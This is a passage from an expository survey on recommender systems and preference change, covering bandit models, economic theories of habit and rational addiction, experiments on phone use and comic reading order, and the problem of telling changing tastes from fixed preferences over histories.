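Users may notice what a platform is doing and respond. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide deliberately whether to start something but have less control over when they stop. The algorithm maximises time spent. Suppose a tempting video keeps a user for 30 minutes and gives them a benefit of 9, while a useful one keeps them for 10 minutes and gives a benefit of 10. If the user would accept either, the algorithm will offer the tempting one.

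To change this, the user has to accept the tempting video less than a third of the time, so that offering it yields less than 10 minutes on average. If enough users with the same interests do so, the algorithm offers them the useful video from the start. If most users really prefer the tempting video, the algorithm offers it by default, and each user who doesn't prefer it has to show this by refusing it.

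In this example, a refusal costs 9 now and brings 1 more in every later round. It is worthwhile only for users who look at least about ten rounds ahead. In general, the user's horizon has to exceed

$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a},$$

where $r_b$ is the benefit of the better item and $r_a$ that of the tempting one. More short-sighted users accept the tempting video every time and so give the algorithm no reason to stop offering it.

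A "not interested" button can make this easier, even if pressing it takes 0.5 in effort. Users can then identify themselves by pressing it while still accepting the tempting video one time in three, which reduces the initial loss from 9 to 6.5 and the necessary horizon from 10 rounds to 7.5. These results assume that users know what benefits them and that the algorithm knows how each kind of user behaves. Short-sighted users lose benefit, but no user's interests change.

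*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who try to protect their opinions from change. An opinion is a number between −1 and 1. Each round it moves to a weighted average of the user's original opinion, the opinions of the people around them and, if they click, the recommended content. Without a click, the opinion is pulled back towards where it started, which is how the model includes hedonic adaptation.

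Suppose a user with no social contacts has an initial opinion of 0, and a platform always recommends content at 1. If each new opinion is a weighted average, with weights of 0.3 on the original opinion, 0.3 on the current one and 0.4 on the recommendation, a user who always clicks ends up at about 0.57. A user who stops clicking moves halfway back to 0 in every round. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's "reactive" users become less likely to click whenever their opinion is too far from the original. If the recommendations and the opinions around them are far enough from their own, their probability of clicking goes to zero, and only other people can still influence them.

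A user who follows the reactive rule is better off than one who clicks at a constant rate if they care enough about keeping their opinion relative to enjoying the content. But the rule only lowers the probability of clicking, so it best protects users who end up ignoring the recommendations altogether.

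## How do economists model consumption that changes later enjoyment?

Since about 1970, economists have studied how consumption changes later enjoyment. In their models the consumer decides what to consume, whereas in the bandit models a platform decides for the user. A smoker, for example, chooses how much to smoke, pays for it, and experiences its effect on how enjoyable later cigarettes are.

### From habits to rational addiction

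In Robert Pollak's 1970 model of *habit formation*, demand depends on past consumption, so someone who drank a lot of coffee last year wants more this year. Pollak's consumers are myopic, meaning they ignore how today's coffee affects next year's demand. In 1973, Harl Ryder and Geoffrey Heal worked out the best consumption plan for an economy whose planner accounts for these effects. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, assumed that individual consumers have this foresight, building on a 1977 paper in which Becker and George Stigler treated tastes as stable.

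A consumer in their model chooses an addictive good $c$ and everything else, $y$, to maximise

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\sigma t}\,u\big(y(t),c(t),S(t)\big)\,dt, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = c(t) - \delta S(t),$$

within a lifetime budget. The *stock* $S$ is a running total of past consumption that fades at rate $\delta$, and $\sigma$ measures impatience. (The full model also lets people spend money on reducing the stock.) It resembles the satiation level of a rebounding arm, but it can affect utility in two ways. It can make the consumer better or worse off directly, and it can change how much the next unit is worth.

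Becker and Murphy use these two effects to model *tolerance* and *reinforcement*. Tolerance means that the same dose gives less satisfaction after heavier past use. Reinforcement means that consuming more now leads to consuming more later. Reinforcement requires the next unit to become more valuable as the stock grows, but that is not enough. A consumer who looks ahead will hold back if each addition to a large stock does more harm than the last. Near a steady level of use, consumption today raises consumption tomorrow only if

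$$(\sigma + 2\delta)\,u_{cS} > -u_{SS},$$

where $u_{cS}$ is how quickly the value of another unit rises with the stock, and $-u_{SS}$ is how quickly the harm from extra stock grows. (Both also include effects on earnings.) This condition is called *adjacent complementarity*, a term from Ryder and Heal, and it is Becker and Murphy's definition of potential addiction. Impatience makes it easier to satisfy, and so does a stock that fades quickly.

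Becker and Murphy call an addiction harmful if the stock built up by past consumption lowers utility or earnings, and beneficial if it raises them. Their examples include jogging, religion and music as well as heroin.

### Two users with the same ratings

Suppose a platform can offer a mobile game in each round, and a stock of past play follows $S_{t+1} = 0.5(S_t + c_t)$, where $c_t$ is 1 if the user plays and 0 otherwise. One user tires of the game and has utility $c(3-S)$. Another gets hooked and has utility $3c + cS - 2S$. The table shows what happens if both users play in rounds 1 to 3, skip rounds 4 and 5, and play again in round 6.

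| Round | 1 (play) | 2 (play) | 3 (play) | 4 (no game) | 5 (no game) | 6 (play) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Utility, satiated user | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | 2.78 |
| Utility, addicted user | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 | −1.75 | −0.88 | 2.78 |

Both users get $3 - S$ whenever they play. They differ only when they don't play, because the addicted user then suffers withdrawal of $2S$. A bandit learner can't observe withdrawal, so it gets identical data from both users under any schedule, including one with pauses.

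The difference would show up in what the users would give up to play. In round 1, both value playing 3 more than not playing. By round 4, the satiated user values it 2.125 more and the addicted user 3.875 more, even though both would rate the game at 2.125. Economists usually have data on purchases and prices, which reflect this difference better than ratings do.

A forward-looking consumer's willingness to pay, however, reflects both present enjoyment and the effect of consumption on later enjoyment, as Auer (2026) points out in *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* It therefore understates present enjoyment if consumption causes fatigue and overstates it if consumption causes craving. In data on American-style cold cereal purchases, allowing for habits in attributes such as sugar made some households' choices easier to explain as consistent.

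### What the consumer and the platform would choose

Becker and Murphy's consumer knows how the stock of past consumption works, feels the withdrawal and makes the plan. A platform has to plan from the rewards it records. To see where the two plans differ, suppose the platform can also offer a podcast that both users always rate 2.2. Withdrawal shows up as restlessness or poor sleep and doesn't affect the podcast's rating. The table gives long-run averages per round.

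| Schedule | Reward the platform records | Satiated user's utility | Addicted user's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the podcast | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Alternate game and podcast | 2.43 | 2.43 | 1.77 |
| Always the game | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Alternating gives the highest recorded reward of any schedule. The satiated user would also choose it, so it suits both that user and the platform. A patient addicted user would never start the game, and alternating is the worst of the three schedules for them. They go through withdrawal every other round, but in the platform's records they appear to enjoy the variety.

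A more capable learner wouldn't help, because the platform has already found the schedule that maximises its objective. The platform would need a measure of how the user feels when not playing.

### Why quitting is abrupt

Now let the addicted user choose between the game and the podcast, with a discount factor of $\beta$ per round. Each game makes the next one worth more, so no plan beats the better of playing every round and never playing. Starting from a stock of $S$, playing every round is better if

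$$\frac{1+S}{1-\beta/2} > \frac{0.2}{1-\beta}.$$

The right-hand side is the podcast's lasting advantage of 0.2 per round. The left-hand side is the benefit of avoiding withdrawal plus the extra enjoyment of the game while the stock builds up.

With $\beta = 0.8$, the user starts playing in round 1 and never stops, while with $\beta = 0.95$, the user quits regardless of the stock, accepting a few bad rounds for a permanent gain. This fits Becker and Murphy's conclusion that people who care less about the future are more prone to harmful addictions.

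With $\beta = 0.9$, the best choice depends on the user's history. If the stock is below a critical level of 0.1, the user never plays and the stock decays, while above that level the user plays forever and the stock rises towards 1. A single game raises the stock from 0 to 0.5, so a user who would never have chosen to start will keep playing if a friend or an autoplay feature gets them to play once. Becker and Murphy similarly argue that a temporary shock, such as peer pressure or the stress of war, can permanently addict a rational person. They note that most American soldiers who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam stopped after returning home, but many did not.

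In the general model, people can consume any amount, and a strong addiction produces an *unstable steady state*, a level of use that would keep the stock constant. People even slightly above it drift towards heavy use, and people slightly below it drift towards abstinence. Becker and Murphy see this pattern in cigarettes and cocaine, which few people consistently use lightly.

If the complementarity is stronger still, consumption jumps at a critical stock, as in the game example. A small rise in price, or a small fall in the stock, can then make a heavy user stop at once. Tapering off is unattractive because each dose is worth less when the doses around it are missing, which is also why alternating does badly in the table. Becker and Murphy conclude that strong addictions end only "cold turkey". Their model can also produce binges if it has two stocks. In their example, eating builds up both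 appetite, which fades quickly and encourages eating, and body weight, which fades slowly and discourages it, so the person cycles between overeating and dieting.

*Stochastic Control of Addiction with State-Dependent Jump Relapse* (Aissi, Ciotir and colleagues, 2026) adds random relapses that are more likely when the stock is high. When consumption has an upper and a lower limit, the best plan again switches between the two.

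### Cigarettes and milk

A rational addict should cut down before an expected price rise, because smoking less now makes it easier to smoke less when cigarettes cost more. A myopic smoker would wait until the price changed. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990) tested this prediction on cigarette sales in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*. They estimated that a permanent 10 percent price rise lowers consumption by 4 percent in the short run and 7.5 percent in the long run. A rise lasting one period lowers it by 3 percent in that period, 1.5 percent in the period after, and about 0.7 percent in the period before.

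The 0.7 percent is the evidence for foresight, since past habits alone could explain everything else. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (Chaloupka, 1990) used data on individuals and found that younger and less educated smokers behave much more myopically than others. *Panel Data Models with Nonadditive Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Fernández-Val and Lee, 2004) re-estimated the cigarette model with a separate price effect for each US state and found large differences between states.

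The usual test for rational addiction checks whether consumption in the previous and next periods helps explain current consumption. Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied it to milk, eggs and oranges, and all three came out as rationally addictive. Their simulations show that this false result can appear when purchases change slowly for any reason, because each period's purchases then resemble those just before and after. It can also appear if even a little of the price variation is a response to demand. They conclude that a time series of total consumption often can't distinguish rational addiction from simple persistence.

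Dragone and Raggi, in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, attribute the paradox to the equation used in the test. With a different equation, milk consumption looks habit-forming but not forward-looking, while cigarette consumption still fits the rational addiction model. The evidence for rational addiction to cigarettes may therefore hold, but a good fit to the model is weak evidence unless the same method also correctly finds that milk is not rationally addictive.

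### Wanting to quit and not quitting

In Becker and Murphy's model, addicts carry out their plans. They compare a smoker who claims to want to quit but doesn't to a single person who claims to want to marry but can't. In their view, the smoker's claim means only that the smoker hasn't yet found a way to make the benefits of quitting exceed the costs. An addict in this model would have no reason to pay for something that merely blocks their own future choices.

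Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, kept the stock but changed how people weigh the present. At each moment, the consumer maximises

$$u_t + b\left(\beta u_{t+1} + \beta^2 u_{t+2} + \dots\right),$$

where $b$ below 1 shrinks everything that isn't happening now. Take the addicted player with $\beta = 0.95$ and a stock of 1. Quitting today instead of tomorrow costs 1.8 now, because the user gets 0.2 from the podcast under withdrawal instead of 2 from the game. It brings a later gain worth 1.81. With $b = 1$, the player just prefers to quit today. With $b = 0.9$, the later gain counts for only 1.63, so the player decides to quit tomorrow. Tomorrow the stock is still 1 and the player makes the same decision, so the game goes on forever even though the plan each day is to stop.

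Gruber and Köszegi also ran a cleaner test of foresight, using tax increases that US states had passed but not yet put into effect, and found that smokers responded in advance. But smokers with $b$ below 1 also look ahead, so this doesn't show that they plan consistently. If smokers do plan consistently, the reason to tax cigarettes is the harm to other people. Gruber and Köszegi estimated that present bias raises the best tax by at least a dollar a pack, because the tax also reduces the harm smokers do to themselves.

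Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel instead model lapses as compulsive use in a "hot" state, which a cue such as an advertisement can trigger. The probability of entering this state rises with the stock of past consumption. *Quantity Limits on Addictive Goods* (Gao, 2024) uses this model to study caps on how much people can consume at once. If people dislike having a high stock, a tighter cap makes them better off as long as it still allows the amount they would choose for immediate enjoyment alone. But a tighter cap can increase deliberate use. For example, a recovering alcoholic may go back to bars if bartenders have to stop serving drunk customers, because a lapse there would be less dangerous than before.

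### Paying people to put down their phones

Sales records rarely separate habit from self-control, so Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment to measure both (*Digital Addiction*, 2021; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022). About 2,000 American adults with Android phones installed an app that recorded their screen time from spring to summer 2020. The study counted time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which came to 153 minutes a day at the start.

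Allcott and colleagues randomly offered a quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during one three-week period, and announced the offer three weeks in advance. Independently, they gave 60 percent of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. The limits took effect the next day.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Change in use while the payment lasted | −56 minutes a day (39%) |
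| First three weeks after the payment ended | −19 minutes a day |
| Next three weeks | −12 minutes a day |
| Change in use with the limit tool, over 12 weeks | −22 minutes a day (16%) |
| Average price participants put on three weeks of the tool | $4.20 |

The payment still had an effect after it ended, which is evidence of habit. The limit tool is evidence of self-control problems, because people used it and would pay for it even though it only restricted them. In the final weeks, 78 percent still had limits that would have reduced their original use.

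Participants seemed to understand the habit but, unlike the rational consumer in the 1988 model, mostly ignore it when deciding how much to use. They predicted quite accurately that the payment would keep reducing their use after it ended, yet they barely cut down in the three weeks before it started. Their estimated response in the second half of that period was about 12 percent of what a fully forward-looking consumer would show.

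The model behind the estimates has a stock that follows $s_{t+1} = \rho(s_t + x_t)$, the same equation as in the game example, where $x_t$ is use over three weeks. Utility is

$$\frac{\eta}{2}x_t^2 + \zeta x_t s_t + \varphi s_t + (\xi_t - p_t)x_t,$$

and at the moment of choice people act as if there were an extra temptation of $\gamma x_t$. The price is $p_t$, and $\xi_t$ and $\eta$ set the demand for a user with no stock. The satiated user in the game example has $\zeta = -1$ and $\varphi = 0$, and the addicted user has $\zeta = 1$ and $\varphi = -2$.

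Allcott and colleagues estimate that $\rho$ is about 0.3 and that $\zeta$ is positive, so use increased later demand over these weeks. They value the temptation at $1.09 an hour. The model predicts that removing it would reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent. That is about twice the direct effect of the limit tool, because less use today also reduces demand in later weeks.

The 31 percent estimate depends on the model, and one result fits the model poorly. If less use weakens the habit, the effect of the limits should have grown over time, but it shrank slightly. The participants were volunteers, the study took place early in the pandemic, and about half of the time freed by the limits went to other apps on the phone. A survey guided participants in setting their limits, and fewer would probably have used the tool without that guidance.

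The experiment could not identify $\varphi$, the direct effect of past use on well-being, which separates the addicted player from someone who has merely formed a habit. Persistence could also come from something harmless, such as learning to use an app or building a network of friends on it. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) value the losses from overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, but their calculation leaves out $\varphi$. They also cite estimates that a single platform benefits American users by between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year, so people can overuse a service and still gain from having it. Participants who received the payment reported slightly better well-being (0.09 standard deviations), mainly because they could concentrate better.

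### An addiction model fitted to short-video records

Platforms have far more usage data than any experiment, and Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, tried to find addiction in it. One of their datasets covers 10,000 volunteers and about a million interactions on a short-video app, and the other covers 1,411 users of the Chinese app Kuaishou. For each video in a viewing session, they fitted

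$$\hat p = aC - \tfrac{1}{2}bC^2 + wCT,$$

where $C$ is the logarithm of the time spent on the video (plus one) and $T$ is a discounted total of earlier viewing in the session. The preference score $\hat p$ adds a predicted click rate to the share of the video that the user watched. Xu and colleagues interpret $w$ as the strength of addiction and $a/b$ as the length of its rising phase, after which fatigue sets in. They found positive $w$ in both datasets, with phases of 6.7 and 4.9 minutes. An e-commerce dataset showed almost no such pattern.

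This is weak evidence of addiction. The equation can't detect withdrawal because it has no term for how users feel when they aren't watching, and the records couldn't supply one. A positive $w$ means that earlier viewing goes with a higher score for watching more of the current video. Someone with a free evening, or a feed that suits them, would produce that pattern too, for much the same reason that milk looks addictive. Watch time also appears on both sides of the equation, since it determines $C$ and the share watched. The printed formula for $T$ gives the most weight to the first videos of the session, whereas a stock that fades would give them the least.

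Xu and colleagues then trained a language model to imitate these users, rewarding it according to the fitted equation. When they reordered the videos to balance categories, the simulated phase shortened from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3 and $w$ turned negative. No real user saw the reordered feeds, so this doesn't test whether variety would break a habit in practice. Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such a simulator to protect teenagers, and that platforms could use it to schedule content that keeps adults coming back without burning them out.

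## Do people's ratings and usage records show these effects?

Ratings and usage records show the patterns that these models predict, but many of these records would show the same patterns even if people's enjoyment never changed. The most direct test is a 2023 experiment by Leqi and colleagues, which varied the order in which people read the same comics.

### The same comics in two orders

Crowdworkers in the United States each read 50 comic strips from five series in under half an hour and rated every strip from 1 to 9. Of the 360 who finished, 316 answered enough questions about the strips correctly to be included. The researchers had randomly assigned them to seven groups. One group of 74 chose which series to read next, and 164 people in four groups got recommendations from bandit algorithms. The other two groups followed fixed schedules. The rotation group (40 people) cycled through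 the five series, and the block group (38 people) read ten strips from each series before moving to the next.

Both fixed schedules contained the same 50 strips, with the strips within each series in the same order. If enjoyment didn't depend on earlier strips, the two groups would give each series about the same average rating. The table shows how much higher the rotation group's average was. Heavy readers read comics daily, and light readers read them less often.

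| Series | All 78 readers | 45 light readers | 33 heavy readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political (liberal) | 0.57 | 1.48 | −0.66 |
| Political (conservative) | 0.45 | 1.27 | −0.69 |
| Family | 0.29 | 0.78 | −0.39 |
| Gag | 0.13 | 0.64 | −0.56 |
| Office | 0.05 | 0.55 | −0.65 |

Leqi and colleagues report that the first three differences for all readers are significant at the 0.1 level, after a correction for testing five series. They conclude that preferences aren't fixed, even within half an hour.

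Some of the differences could come from timing. If people tire of comics in general, the block group will give low ratings to whichever series it reads last. The session totals are easier to interpret because each round counts once in both groups, so this effect cancels out. The rotation group's ratings added up to 316.5 on average and the block group's to 301.6, a difference of 0.30 points per strip in the direction satiation predicts.

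The evidence is weaker than the paper's tests suggest. The confidence intervals come from resampling single ratings, which treats ten ratings from each of 40 people as 400 independent observations. But one person's ratings aren't independent, because someone who rates generously does so 50 times. The paper gives 95 percent ranges for the totals, 216 to 417 for rotation and 201 to 427 for blocks. These ranges are so wide that they must describe the spread between people, not the uncertainty in the average.

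That spread implies a standard error of about 0.25 for the difference in average rating between the two groups, so 0.30 is little more than one standard error. For a single series the standard error is typically at least as large. The difference of 0.57 would then be just over two standard errors, and the other two differences would no longer be significant. According to the paper, its p-values come from shuffling whole people between the groups, which would avoid the problem. But the p-values match the intervals almost exactly, so they are probably too small as well. To detect a difference of 0.30 four times out of five, a study would need about 210 people in each group.

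The opposite signs for light and heavy readers come from even smaller groups, with only 17 heavy readers in rotation and 16 in blocks. By the same calculation, the light readers' average preference of 0.94 for rotation is nearly three standard errors from zero, and the heavy readers' preference of 0.59 for blocks is about one and a half. The matching signs across all five series add little evidence, because the same people rated all five. A few generous raters among the heavy readers in the block group would be enough to make the whole column negative.

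The ratings over time also make the light readers' result more convincing. Both groups started with the same strip, so any effect of order has to build up. The gap between the groups widened over the session for light readers but stayed fairly steady for heavy readers, as it would if the two groups contained different people. Still, enthusiasts may well come to like a series more as they read ten strips in a row, and the contrast is large enough to be worth testing on more people.

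### Satisfaction and the wish to choose

After the 50 strips, participants said whether the sequence had captured their preferences well and whether they would rather choose comics themselves or get recommendations.

| Group | Average rating | Captured preferences well | Would rather choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose for themselves | 6.39 | 81% | 72% |
| Upper-confidence-bound rule | 6.47 | 75% | 50% |
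| Thompson sampling | 6.25 | 73% | 68% |
| Explore, then commit | 6.49 | 77% | 59% |
| Greedy, with a random pick 10% of the time | 6.15 | 80% | 59% |
| Rotation | 6.33 | 78% | 63% |
| Blocks | 6.03 | 63% | 66% |

Leqi and colleagues compared each other group's satisfaction with that of the people who chose for themselves. Only the block group was significantly less satisfied, and the interval for that difference runs from about 1 to 35 percentage points. People who chose for themselves were the most satisfied and the most eager to keep choosing, but they gave no higher ratings than people who followed the better algorithms. They may also have been judging their own choices when they said the sequence suited them.

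The groups ranked differently on ratings than on satisfaction. The mostly greedy algorithm had the second-lowest ratings but the second-highest satisfaction. With about 40 people per group, neither ranking is reliable, and Leqi and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory.

### Recency and gaps in usage records

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of Repeat Consumption*, used location check-ins, clicks on businesses in Google Maps, Wikipedia visits and YouTube viewing to predict which of their past choices people would repeat. The best predictor was how recently a person had made the choice. In the model, the probability of repeating the choice from $t$ steps ago is proportional to a weight that falls as a power of $t$ and, for large $t$, exponentially. Adding a measure of each item's quality improved the predictions, but quality alone predicted repeats less well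 than recency.

This looks like the opposite of satiation, since a recovering arm is least attractive just after a pull. But people also return to a café because they live near it, and a recent visit is a sign that they do.

Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016), in *Modeling User Consumption Sequences*, studied how people stop returning to an item. The gaps between uses grow before a user abandons the item. This looks like increasing boredom, but their model, which doesn't include boredom, also produces growing gaps. They attribute the growth to selection, because the analysis includes only items that users eventually dropped.

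Suppose that after each play of a song, a listener returns to it soon with probability 0.9 and after a long gap with probability 0.1. After returning from a long gap, the listener forgets the song for good half the time. Only a tenth of all gaps are long, but the last gap before the listener forgets the song is always long. The listener never tires of the song, since the chance of another play is no lower after a hundred plays than after one.

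Other researchers build boredom into the model. Kapoor, Subbian and colleagues (2015), in *Just in Time Recommendations*, assume that a listener is in one of two hidden states towards each familiar song. Plays come close together in the "sensitization" state and far apart in the "boredom" state. Kapoor (2014) gives the details in *Models of Dynamic User Preferences and their Applications to Recommendation and Retention*. The data are four months of plays by nearly 700 users of the music service Last.fm, three for fitting the model and one for testing it.

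In the fitted model, the chance of returning to a song in the sensitization state is highest immediately and then falls, while in the boredom state it rises to a peak before falling. The longer a song has been in either state, the more likely it is to move to the other, as tiring and recovery would predict. The model's error in predicting the logarithm of the next gap was 0.98, compared with 1.19 for a model with a constant rate of return. When the fitted model recommended ten songs for a session, the listener played 16.4 percent of them, compared with 13.3 percent for a rule that gives recent plays more weight. The gain was proportionally larger for songs that the model put in the boredom state (5.1 against 2.2 percent).

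### A curve for new songs

Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023), in *Ex2Vec*, looked for growing and fading enjoyment in records from the music service Deezer. They took songs released in August 2022 and followed 52,000 listeners until December, counting a song as played if the listener heard more than 80 percent of it. They grouped listener-song pairs by total number of exposures. At the first exposure, listeners played about 62 percent of songs in every group. That share then fell in the group with 5 to 16 exposures, but in the groups with 17 to 50 it first rose to a peak, which was higher in groups with more exposures.

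*Discovery Dynamics*, an earlier study by the same researchers (2022), found the same inverted U for new songs. For classic rock, which listeners probably already knew, the share fell from the start.

The *Ex2Vec* model gives each listener and song a distance $d_0$, which roughly stands for unfamiliarity. Past plays at times $t_j$ shorten the distance, and their effect fades:

$$d(t) = \max\left(d_0 - \lambda \sum_j (t - t_j + c)^{-1/2},\ 0\right), \qquad \text{interest} = \alpha\, d(t) + \beta\, d(t)^2 + \text{constants}.$$

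The sum measures accumulated past plays, as in rebounding bandits, but each play's weight decays as a power of time instead of by a fixed proportion per round, so old plays fade more slowly. The exponent comes from research on human memory, not from the Deezer data.

With a negative $\beta$, interest is highest at a moderate distance. Suppose interest at distance $d$ is $4d - d^2$. A song that starts at distance 3 has an interest of 3. Repeated plays reduce the distance, so interest rises to 4 at distance 2, then falls to 3 at distance 1 and 0 at distance 0. If the listener stops playing the song, its distance returns to 3. Interest in a song that starts at distance 1 only falls with repetition, so the same formula covers both acquired tastes and songs that wear out.

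Sguerra and colleagues tested whether the model could predict if a listener would play or skip a song at each exposure. Its accuracy was 64.3 percent, on a measure where guessing scores 50. The best alternative, which assumes that listeners will repeat their last action, scored 59.9 percent. Sguerra and colleagues did not test a version without the curve. The model also has separate terms for each listener and each song, so some of the gain may come from differences in how much music listeners play and how popular the songs are.

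### When nobody changes

Economists call a real effect of past consumption on present choices *state dependence*. Lasting differences between users can look just like it.

Suppose half of a service's users repeat a song with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, however often they have heard it. The average repeat rate starts at 0.5. Nine in ten of those who repeat once belong to the first half, so their repeat rate is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. After two repeats it is 0.89. An analyst who plotted these rates would see what looks like a habit forming, with the diminishing returns that models of rising bandits assume. In the second row of the table, every repeat lowers a user's own probability by a tenth.

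| Repeats so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat rate if nobody changes | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Repeat rate if everyone tires | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The rates in the second row form an inverted U, although no user grew to like the song. The rate rises at first only because most of the people who don't care for the song have dropped out.

Sguerra and colleagues partly avoid this by grouping listeners by their total number of exposures, so that roughly the same people contribute to each whole curve. But that total is itself an outcome, because listeners with 39 or more exposures are those who kept going. If people drop a song soon after they start skipping it, each curve will fall near its end. The best evidence that liking grew is that all the groups started at 62 percent. If the eventual enthusiasts had liked the songs more from the start, they would probably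 have skipped fewer at the first exposure. Even so, they may have needed a hearing or two to find out that a song suited them, which is different from coming to like it.

The two-state model has the same difficulty, because short gaps tend to follow short gaps both when the listener is going through a phase and when the song is a lasting favourite. Kapoor and colleagues sort pairs of listener and song into 25 clusters by how often the listener plays the song, which removes some of the lasting differences but not those within a cluster. More than 90 percent of the pairs had fewer than ten repeats, too few to fit a model to each pair.

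Users who leave the service distort ratings in a similar way. Suppose half the users rate a game 8 and half rate it 4, everyone's rating falls by one point a week, and users quit when their rating drops below 3.5. The average rating rises from 6 in the first week to 7 in the second, although everyone likes the game less.

### When the system chooses the exposure

A recommender usually repeats what it predicts a user will like. If it replays a song only to people who finished it, the tenth play will have a high completion rate even if everyone has begun to tire of the song. A long gap between plays may also mean that the recommender stopped offering the song, not that the listener was bored.

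Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, found a case of this at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. They looked for behavior that comes before an occasional user becomes a regular one. An unusually high number of clicks on a given day was a good sign, but the number of clicks depends heavily on how many items a user sees. When the researchers divided clicks by items shown and compared the result with the user's recent norm, more clicking became a bad sign. Saving items was a good sign either way.

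Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, searched film ratings and Last.fm records for the point at which more variety stops helping users. They had several recommenders produce lists that the users never saw, and one measure of benefit was whether a list contained the item the user chose next. A list full of unfamiliar items will usually predict past choices badly, whether or not people tire of novelty. Users with short histories seemed to reach this point sooner, but the recommenders also had less information about them.

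### A campaign that taught the recommender

In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video platform ran a week-long campaign of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. For a random tenth of users, the recommender ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 of these users with a control group of 100,000 others. About 18 percent of the campaign group received one of the videos, and 2 percent of the control group did.

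Late-night use rose by 14.8 percent in the campaign group, and total use rose by 2.2 percent. The higher ranking ended with the campaign, but late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher eight weeks later. This would look like an acquired taste in usage records alone, because people saw celebrities and then watched more for two months.

Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to the recommender. Before the campaign, it had rarely offered celebrity videos to some users who liked them, so it had little data on their interest. The campaign supplied that data. The recommender then offered these users more from categories popular with celebrity fans, such as games and anime, and a smaller share of cars and books. Use of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same.

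The campaign group also became more willing to watch what the recommender offered in almost all categories. If the videos had changed people's tastes, willingness should have risen most in categories close to celebrity entertainment, but the rise had no significant relation to how close a category was to celebrity content ($p = 0.23$). Luo and colleagues think the recommender had become better at picking videos within each category.

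This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment randomised only the campaign, not the recommender's learning. Luo and colleagues can't fully rule out that the videos also made people fonder of the platform as a whole. They expected the recommender to learn most about users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this expectation, but none is statistically significant.

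### Designs that separate the explanations

In the comics experiment, the researchers set the order of the strips, so no recommender could favour strips that a reader already liked. A larger version could randomly assign each person some series to read in rotation and others to read in blocks. Generous raters would then affect both schedules equally.

The order of items alone doesn't show whether enjoyment recovers after a break. Testing that requires breaks of random length. After ten strips from one comic series, some readers could return to it immediately, some after twenty other strips and some the next day. Ratings would rise with the length of the break if readers were satiated, but stay low if the series had worn out. In ordinary usage records, users choose their own breaks, and those who return soonest are often those who like the item most. To tell satiation from addiction, researchers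 would also have to ask people how they feel during the break.

The experiment that paid people to use their phones less gave them a rest of this kind, and their use stayed lower after the payments ended. But the apps' recommenders were also learning from these people during that time, so some of the lasting effect may have come from the recommenders.

A platform could separate a change in users' tastes from a change in its recommender by withholding an item from a random group of users and later offering everyone the same menu. After the sleep campaign, for example, it could have shown both groups the same random selection of videos for a day. The campaign group would watch more of the celebrity videos if the campaign had given people a taste for celebrities, but the two groups would watch about equally if only the recommender had changed. The comparison has to include people who stopped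 using the app. Otherwise, a campaign that drove away everyone who disliked celebrities would appear to have made celebrities more popular.

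## Do these models describe changing preferences, or fixed preferences over histories?

Suppose an experiment showed that watching celebrity videos made people enjoy them more. Their tastes may have changed, or they may always have preferred familiar celebrities, and watching the videos only made these celebrities familiar. The ratings are consistent with both descriptions, and so is the mathematics of every model in which past choices affect later rewards.

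### One utility for a whole history

Let $r_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the expected reward in round $t$ after the pulls $x_1,\dots,x_t$, and add up the rewards of a whole sequence:

$$U(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

The function $U$ is fixed and assigns a value to each complete sequence. A person who had $U$ as their utility from the start would choose the sequence that maximises total reward in the original model. If a policy reacts to random outcomes, the history has to include them, and the person maximises the expected value of $U$. Every optimal policy and regret bound therefore holds whether the user's tastes change or the user has one fixed preference over histories.

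We also can't infer from the best policy how much the user enjoys each round. Suppose a model gives a first evening of opera a low reward and later ones a high reward. If we move 2 points from the second evening to the first in every sequence that starts with opera, each sequence's total stays the same, so the best policy does too, but the first evening is now more enjoyable.

But writing down $U$ doesn't show that anyone has that preference. A person's own ranking of histories may differ from the ranking by total reward.

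### Two listeners with the same ratings

Clara can spend two evenings on jazz or two on opera. She knows in advance that she would rate the jazz evenings 1 and 1, and the opera evenings 0 and 4. She chooses opera. She ranks the opera pair above the jazz pair both before the first evening and after the second, so a fixed preference over sequences describes her well.

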